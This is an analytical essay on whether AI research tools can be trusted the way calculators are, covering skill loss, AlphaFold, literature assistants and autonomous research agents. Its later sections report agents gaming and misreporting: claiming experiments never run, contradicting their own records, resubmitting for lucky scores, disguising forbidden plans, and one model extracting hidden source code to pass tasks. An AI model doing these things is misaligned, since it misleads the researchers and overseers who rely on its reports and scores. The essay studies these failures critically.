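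People don't forget fractions in fifteen minutes, so these results are mainly about effort. The participants knew that their pay was fixed and that wrong answers carried no penalty. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem ought to take, which makes unaided work feel harder. That could be serious for a doctoral student who has to spend three weeks on an analysis that an AI does in minutes. But the researchers tested people only minutes after removing the chatbot, so the effect could also be a brief annoyance. They cite two other experiments, on high-school pupils practising mathematics and on undergraduates doing coursework, in which people who had used AI also did worse later without it.

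As in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, scores varied with how people used the AI. In the second experiment, the 61% who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, almost the same as people who never had AI. The groups had scored about equally on the test beforehand, but people chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for answers may have cared less about the task.

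Liu and colleagues also reply directly to the calculator objection, arguing that a tool can do fractions for an adult, but a child who never masters them will struggle to reach algebra. A discipline could accept that most of its members no longer do a task by hand and still want them all to have done it once.

### What doctoral students say

The people who might fill a reserve are now doing doctorates. In *Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work*, Angelini and Lyrvall (2026) analysed a survey that *Nature* ran in mid-2025, in which 3,785 doctoral students in science and medicine from 107 countries said how comfortable they were with using AI for five research tasks. They sorted the students into four groups by their pattern of answers.

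The largest group, 44%, was fairly comfortable using AI to follow and summarise the literature, but much less comfortable using it to write papers, analyse data or design experiments. Another 34% were uncomfortable with all five tasks, 16% were broadly comfortable with all of them, and 7% mostly answered that they didn't know. Students early in their doctorates did not differ noticeably from those further on.

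This is mildly encouraging for the community view, because most of these students seem reluctant to give up the work at the centre of their profession. But they chose to take part, and their comfort with handing over a task doesn't show how well they can do it themselves. Some 53% already used AI for their research daily or weekly, and the tools have improved a lot since. The students are also most willing to hand over literature summaries, where mistakes seldom come to light, so their choices are not the ones that would best protect the skill of detecting errors. Someone could carefully do every analysis by hand and still never learn to read a literature critically.

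### Testing a reserve

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) sorts existing studies by whether researchers assigned access to AI at random and whether they tested people without it. Many figures that look useful come from studies that lack one of these features. For example, students score much higher on assignments where AI is available than in supervised exams without it, but exams also differ from assignments in format, timing and stakes.

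Universities could run a better test with new doctoral students. One group would use AI from the first day, another would do their first year's analyses by hand, and a third would let AI do the analysis but have to explain every step to a supervisor. A year after the training ended, all the students would look for planted errors in AI-written analyses from their own field, then redo one analysis from the raw data without AI. Detecting an effect half the size of Shen and Tamkin's would take roughly 120 students in each group, so several universities would have to take part.

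If students who only explained the AI's analyses caught as many errors as those who had worked by hand, scientists could learn to catch errors without learning to do the analyses themselves, and it would be enough for a small group of scientists to keep that skill. If only the students who had worked by hand caught errors well, every scientist would need to have done the work at some point, even if few kept it up.

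A discipline could test its reserve of specialists more directly by picking 100 recent AI-assisted analyses and asking the specialists, without notice, to redo them by hand within a month. The number of analyses finished would measure the reserve's capacity, and the time it took to find the specialists would show whether anyone knew who they were. The Navy could run a similar test by feeding one ship's receiver a false position in safe waters and timing how long the crew took to notice.

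## Whether AI research tools meet the three conditions

A pocket calculator meets all three of the critics' conditions, since engineers have verified it, its failures are mostly obvious, and many people can still do long division. In late 2026, scientists hand work to four main kinds of AI system, which predict protein structures, search and summarise the literature, analyse data, or carry out whole studies. All four currently meet the condition of fallback competence, largely because most working scientists learned their trade before the tools existed. They differ much more in whether anyone has verified them and whether users can tell when they fail.

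### Protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Working out the shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, predicts it from the order of the amino acids. Tomašev and colleagues, who also work at Google DeepMind, cite the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry as a measure of AlphaFold's success.

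A competition called CASP provides a better measure. Every two years since 1994, its organisers have collected proteins whose structures laboratories have determined but not yet published. Competitors receive only the order of the amino acids and must submit their predictions by a deadline. Independent assessors compare the predictions with the experimental structures. The main score is the average of the percentages of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their experimental positions. (An ångström is roughly the width of an atom.) A score of about 90 is roughly as good as an experiment, and AlphaFold's median score in 2020 was 92.4.

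AlphaFold also gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100. Its developers advise users to rely on scores above 70 and to suspect that a stretch scoring below 50 has no fixed shape. When they ran the system on almost every human protein in 2021, 58% of the amino acids scored above 70. The other 42% may be badly wrong, but their low scores warn users, so these errors are not silent. The scores are themselves predictions, so they need testing too. Jumper and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, compared them with structures published after the system's training data ended and found them a good guide to accuracy.

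AlphaFold's confidence ratings are an imperfect guide to its accuracy. Terwilliger and colleagues compared its predictions with data from X-ray experiments. Many matched closely, but some that AlphaFold had rated very highly were distorted or had whole sections at the wrong angle. The version they tested also does not account for drugs and other molecules attached to a protein, which can change its shape. They recommend treating the predictions as very useful hypotheses.

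AlphaFold's users can often tell in advance whether its prediction is likely to be accurate. AlphaFold compares a protein with related ones from other species, and its accuracy falls sharply when it finds fewer than about thirty. A biologist can count these relatives before trusting the result. Users of most other AI tools have no similar way to tell whether a tool will handle a problem well.

The calculator comparison therefore holds fairly well for AlphaFold when a scientist wants the shape of one ordinary protein and checks the confidence scores. It is weaker for newer uses. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, but it sometimes predicts an orderly structure for a stretch that has none. The previous version rarely made this error, although AlphaFold 3 usually gives those stretches low confidence.

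Fallback competence matters for AI research tools in a way it doesn't for calculators, because researchers need it to test new versions. Laboratories still add more than ten thousand experimental structures a year to the public archive. If they stopped because AlphaFold was good enough, CASP would run out of unpublished structures to test predictions against, and nobody could verify the next version.

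### Searching and summarising the literature

Literature assistants find papers by meaning instead of by keyword, and many summarise what they find. *Charting the Future of Scholarly Knowledge with AI* (Jiomekong, McGinty and colleagues, 2026) mentions Semantic Scholar, Elicit and Scite, among others. Scientists publish about three million papers a year, and more than 200 million already exist, so some offloading is unavoidable.

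Invented citations still get into print. Emami and colleagues cite an audit by GPTZero, which makes software for detecting AI text. The audit confirmed 100 invented citations in 51 papers that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had accepted in 2025. Another conference, ACL, found more than 100 accepted papers in 2026 that cited nonexistent works. All these papers had passed peer review, so the reviewers had not looked up the references.

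These numbers are small compared with the size of the literature. NeurIPS accepted more than 5,000 papers that year, so about 1% were affected. If each paper had 50 references, one reference in 2,500 was invented. The audits cover only papers that people submitted under their own names, after whatever checking they did, so they are weak evidence of how often the assistants invent references before anyone checks.

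Misread citations are far more common. *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Wu et al., 2025) checked whether the sources that language models gave for medical statements supported them. Even when GPT-4o could search the web, its sources did not support about 30% of its statements. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current assistants probably do better. People also misread papers. In 2025, Baethge and Jergas pooled 46 audits of medical journals and found that about 17% of citations did not properly support the claim attached to them, and about half of these errors were serious. The two figures are not directly comparable, because one counts a chatbot's statements and the other counts citations in published articles, but they suggest that the gap between a language model and a careless author was already modest.

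The hardest error to check for is a missing paper. For some questions, mostly in medicine, teams of reviewers have spent months searching for every relevant trial and published a list to compare the assistant's results against. If a team found 40 trials and the assistant finds 36 of them, it has missed a tenth of the list. But the reviewers may have missed trials too.

The comparison with calculators holds for search results but not for summaries used instead of reading the papers. A reader can easily check a search result by opening the paper, and a bad one wastes a few minutes. Errors in a summary are hard to see, and nobody has established how often they occur. According to Jiomekong and colleagues, many researchers still search and read by hand, partly because they don't know the tools or lack ones suited to their field. Fallback competence is therefore not yet a concern.

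### Analysing data

Language models now write and run code well, so an analyst can describe an analysis in a sentence and have the result in minutes. If the description specifies every choice, using the model resembles using a calculator, but few descriptions are that complete.

*Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge* (2026) tested whether AI agents could reproduce published astronomy results from the papers alone. The Russian technology site iXBT describes the study in *ИИ может найти нужные данные в научной статье, выполнить расчёты* (2026). In the test case, the researchers fixed twelve versions of one analysis in advance, combining different ways of selecting objects, masking parts of the sky and correcting the measured parallax (the apparent shift in a star's position as the Earth moves). The answers ranged from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs (a kiloparsec is about 3,260 light years),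 and only one matched the published value of about 2.70.

The mismatch came from a small correction to the parallax. Astronomers find a distance in kiloparsecs by dividing 1 by the parallax in thousandths of an arcsecond. A star with a measured parallax of 0.10 seems to be 10 kiloparsecs away, but adding the paper's correction of 0.02 makes the parallax 0.12 and the distance 8.3. The agents could read the correction in the paper, but they did not recognise that the result depended on it until the analysis showed its effect. A user who saw only one of the twelve answers would have had no reason to doubt it.

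The original papers are partly to blame. The researchers tried the same exercise on 13 articles from *Nature* and found that ambiguities in 11 of them left the sequence of steps unclear. A human astronomer would have filled some of those gaps from experience or written to ask about them.

AI agents seldom ask users questions. Emami and colleagues ran an agent based on GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, on ten research tasks. They let it question the user and encouraged it to, but it asked only one question across all ten tasks. When the instructions forced it to ask before every action, it asked 92 questions and its score fell from 0.39 to 0.24, although the only reply it got was a standard message telling it to carry on. A larger model might judge better when to ask. But this agent filled the gaps with its own assumptions, whereas AlphaFold marks the parts of a prediction that users should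 doubt.

In *AI agents fail at independent clinical data analysis* (2026), the physician Yusuf Yeşil reports a similar pattern in medicine, summarising a study in which agents drafted excellent research plans but repeatedly made the same silent coding errors.

So the calculator comparison holds when an AI tool runs an analysis that an expert has fully specified, since the expert can check the output against a hand calculation on a small sample. It doesn't hold when the tool chooses the analysis. Most of the doctoral students in *Nature*'s survey were uncomfortable handing over data analysis, which suggests that the skill will last for some years.

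### Whole studies on open questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, ran the most careful test so far of agents that carry out a whole research project. They found two groups of researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS but not yet made them public, and gave each paper's main question to an agent. The agents therefore could not find the answers online, and the researchers, who had spent months on the questions, could referee the results. One question was how to control the personality traits of language models, and the other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike its training data.

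Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 for six days, with $3,000 of model use, rented processors and full internet access. The original authors scored the results 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished manuscripts. People stepped in only for practical matters such as a software fault and a deadline extension. Before the study, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The original authors also thought the agents' first ideas were sensible and close to their own.

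The agents lacked judgment about evidence. The second agent tried six approaches, rejected them all within fourteen hours based on small tests, and spent the remaining days writing a paper arguing that no detector of the kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". AI reviewers had raised many of the same criticisms as the human experts, and the agents' own reviewing tool never accepted a draft, but the agents responded by adding caveats. Both agents stopped with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

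The study covered only two papers, too few to estimate a success rate. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own preferred solutions. Several members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and they acknowledge this as a possible bias. However, the team repeated one of the two experiments with a different model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw most of the same failures. The scores were also too low for friendlier reviewers to have made much difference.

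*Into the Unknown* (2026), a larger study, found worse problems. Scientists at American national laboratories each suggested an unpublished follow-up to an existing paper and listed the requirements for a good one. Nine agents each attempted 15 follow-ups, in fields such as plasma physics and computational chemistry. None of the 135 papers met all the requirements, and 114 failed an integrity check, usually because they claimed work the agent had never done or reported numbers that contradicted its own records. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) adds that the 21 papers that passed came from only three of the nine agents.

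The check was strict. According to a follow-up, *Beyond fabrication* (2026), an AI judge, GPT-6 Astra, marked each paper against a list of yes-or-no criteria, and a paper had to satisfy every criterion that counted. A paper with a 95% chance of satisfying each of 30 criteria would pass only 21% of the time. Some human papers would fail too. But reporting an experiment nobody ran is a serious failure by any standard, and a reader who saw only the manuscript could not detect it. Kirgis and colleagues saw less of this. Assistant agents misreported results five times, and the main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught all five.

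### Whole studies with a score to improve

Claude Opus 4.8 did much better in another study published that August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked agents built on Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, such as agreeing with a user's false beliefs, lying under pressure or answering disguised harmful requests. For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a way to retrain the model, trained it for about half an hour, received a score, read the others' results and tried again.

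The score combined three to five public tests. For each test, the researchers calculated what fraction of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the new model had closed. They then took the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if any fraction is zero. An agent that closed half the gap on two tests and none on a third would score zero, while an ordinary average would give it 33%. So an agent could not succeed by improving only on the easy tests.

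The agents' best methods reduced all ten behaviours. They also worked on a test the agents never saw, in most of a set of simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For seven of the behaviours, 28 people with experience in AI safety also contributed ideas, with up to eight hours each, and the best agent method beat the best human idea for all seven.

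The comparison with people is less impressive than it sounds, as Chen and colleagues accept. The people submitted one idea and could not revise it, while the agents' best result was picked from about 150. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also makes the chosen method look better than it is. If 150 methods were equally good and chance moved each score by about two points, the top one would look about five points better than it was. In three of the seven cases, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities, so the agents had little to beat. The agents' results on the test they never saw are stronger evidence, because luck on the first set of tests would not carry over to it.

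The researchers flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In others, agents imitated the tests in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan. None of these attempts became a reported result. The program that looked for cheating was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it might share the agents' blind spots. Chen and colleagues warn that an agent more intent on its score could hide its cheating better.

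The same model failed on Kirgis's questions and succeeded on Chen's. Chen's agents had a target that someone else had defined and a separate program that measured their progress, while Kirgis's agents had to decide what would count as an answer.

Even a well-defined score becomes hard to read if the model attacks it. METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June on a set of software tasks. It reports results as a time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. On one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The result depends on what METR does with such attempts:

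| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | more than 270 hours | beyond the range METR trusts |

Counting cheating as failure may underrate the model, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving the attempts out removes the data for several of the longest tasks, which explains the very wide interval. The Decoder notes that only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. METR considers none of the three figures robust, and judged from other evidence that Sol was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

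An agent can do well on a test without having the ability being tested, so a good result is evidence of that ability only if the testers have ruled out the other ways of getting it. Calculator tests don't have this problem, because a calculator can get the right answer only by calculating it.

### The tools compared

The calculator comparison fails for agents that investigate open questions and partly holds for agents that improve an independent score. The table gives the verdict for each kind of tool and the evidence for each condition.

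| Tool | Has someone verified it? | Can users detect its failures? | Can people still do the work? | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure predictors | Yes, in blind tests on unpublished proteins (Jumper and colleagues) | Mostly, through confidence scores, though some confident predictions are wrong (Terwilliger and colleagues) | Yes, and predictions still need checking by experiment (Terwilliger and colleagues) | Largely, for single proteins |
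| Literature assistants | Not for summaries; 30% of one model's statements lacked support (Wu and colleagues) | Invented references yes, if anyone looks them up (Emami and colleagues) | Yes, many still work by hand (Jiomekong and colleagues) | In part: for finding papers |
| Data-analysis assistants | Only where the right result is known (*Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge*) | Poorly, since twelve plausible analyses disagreed (same study) | Yes, and most doctoral students are uneasy about handing it over (Angelini and Lyrvall) | In part: for fully specified analyses |
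| Agents on open questions | No, experts rejected both papers (Kirgis and colleagues) | Often only from the agent's records (*Into the Unknown*) | Yes, the original authors had done it (Kirgis and colleagues) | No |
| Agents improving a set score | Yes, on a test they never saw (Chen and colleagues) | Mostly, with monitoring of the code and the scores (Chen and colleagues) | Yes, 28 researchers proposed methods of their own (Chen and colleagues) | In part: where the score measures the real goal |

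Machine-checked proofs would come near the top of such a table.

### Falling error rates and fallible people

Optimists can accept most of this table and argue that it will soon be out of date. *EXP-Bench* (Kon et al., 2026) tested agents on 461 tasks based on experiments from published AI papers. The agents scored between 20% and 35% on separate parts of the job, such as designing the experiment or writing correct code, but completed only 0.5% of experiments in full. Kirgis's agents completed all the engineering for two research projects. This is a large change, but the tests are different, so the results don't give a rate of improvement.

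Success on whole studies can also rise suddenly. If a study has five steps and an agent gets each right 35% of the time, independently, it completes the whole study 0.5% of the time. If its success on each step rises to 90%, it completes 59% of studies. Someone who tracks only finished studies would see almost no change for a long time, then rapid improvement. This argument is most convincing for steps such as coding, where the agent can tell whether it has succeeded. It is less convincing for choosing a good question, where Kirgis's agents could not fix their failures by trying again.

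The optimists' other argument is that we should compare AI tools with actual scientists, who make many mistakes. Besides the misread citations in medical journals, analysts can disagree even when they have the same data. Silberzahn and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, gave 29 teams the same records and asked whether football referees show more red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. Peer review is unreliable too. As Kirgis and colleagues recount, NeurIPS twice had two committees judge the same papers, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review.

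A project that ran from August to November 2026 seems to be direct evidence in favour of AI research tools. Thirty-five laboratories let 936 agents choose hypotheses, run experiments, publish and review one another's work. iXBT's *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026) reports that two AI judges compared 202 of the agents' papers with similar papers by people, without knowing which were which. The agents' papers scored 9.02 out of 10 for experimental rigour, against 7.00 for the human papers, but slightly lower on novelty, at 7.05 against 7.45. The agents also found substantial errors in published papers by people.

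The rigour scores are less trustworthy than they seem. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* reports that when review relied on the text alone, agents overlooked errors in the experimental code and often overstated findings of no effect. Running the code exposed flaws that AI reviewers had missed in the text. A high rigour score from AI judges may therefore mean only that a manuscript reads as rigorous. The scores also understate the difference in originality. About 89% of the human papers introduced a new method, concept or type of problem, compared with 20% of the agents' papers.

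Fujimura's *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) offers similar evidence. All five runs of a system that chose its own questions produced a paper whose results could be recomputed from its records, and AI reviewers rated the papers at or near the standard of a workshop, a less selective venue than a main conference. Fujimura reports every run, which guards against reporting only the successes, but the ratings came from AI models that read only the papers.

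The optimists are right that a tool should be judged against the work that people would otherwise do. But AI tools may share mistakes that independent human teams would not. Bisht and colleagues asked twelve leading models from four providers for hypotheses in two natural sciences and found that the answers converged.

### New problems and new versions

Sceptics' first objection is that test scores do not cover new problems. Bisht and colleagues argue that the difficulty depends on how quickly and completely a system gets feedback on its errors. A proof checker reports an error within seconds. A computer simulation of a new battery material takes hours and only indicates whether the material is stable. Making the material can take months, and the result still needs interpreting. Bisht and colleagues accept that AI may work autonomously in mathematics but doubt that it can yet do so in a laboratory.

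This fits the evidence well. AlphaFold's testers get new problems from laboratories every two years, and Chen's agents got a new score every hour or so. There is no such feedback on questions that nobody has answered yet. Tomašev and colleagues likewise expect progress to be fastest in fields where computers can check the results. They warn against replacing experiments with simulations, because agents are good at finding solutions that work in the simulation but fail in reality.

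A second objection is that the tools keep changing. An engineer can verify a calculator once and rely on it for decades. To be 95% confident that an AI assistant makes a serious error in fewer than one analysis in a hundred, a laboratory would need to check about 300 analyses and find no serious errors. If an expert can check two a day, that takes 150 working days, or about seven months. By then the developer may well have replaced the model. Kirgis and colleagues were already planning to test newer models when they published.

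An old result often sets a minimum for a new version's ability, but not necessarily for its trustworthiness. In METR's results, Sol was a strong new model but had the highest rate of detected cheating. A laboratory can avoid the problem by keeping an old version. Anyone can do this with AlphaFold 2, whose code and parameters are public, but users of a hosted assistant depend on the company to keep the old model available.

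### More papers than anyone can check

The sceptics' third objection is that AI tools produce research faster than people can check it. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field up to June 2026, mentions a system that writes a paper for about $15 and another that produced 100 papers in 228 hours. If a referee needs six hours for each paper, reviewing those 100 papers takes 600 hours, so nine and a half days of output requires 15 working weeks of review. A serious check takes longer. Kirgis's team reports in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology that it spent more than a hundred hours analysing the logs of its few runs.

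Software can do part of this checking. Maier (2026) reports in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* that the agents kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers to their source files. Such a ledger would catch many of the faults that caused the papers in *Into the Unknown* to fail, where numbers contradicted the records. Maier also reports that 20 of the 62 agents in the first laboratory publicly corrected their own claims before publication. Most of the experiments used language models small enough for others to rerun the code. Scientists seem to want this kind of access. EconoTimes' *Ai2 study finds scientists want checks on AI research agents* (2026) describes interviews with 17 American researchers who wanted to see how agents carry out their work, though they disagreed on which tasks to hand over.

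A ledger cannot show whether an experiment was worth running or whether its results support the conclusion. Nguyen made this objection to the paper about detectors. At the end of the 936-agent project, people still had to review the studies and decide which results deserved attention.

The number of people who can check studies properly limits how many studies are useful. A laboratory whose senior scientists have 30 hours a week for checking can properly assess five papers at six hours each. If its agents write fifty, it can check a tenth of each paper, or check five and set the other 45 aside. It could also have the agents work mainly on problems with an independent score, as Chen's did, and spend the 30 hours checking whether the score measures what the laboratory cares about.
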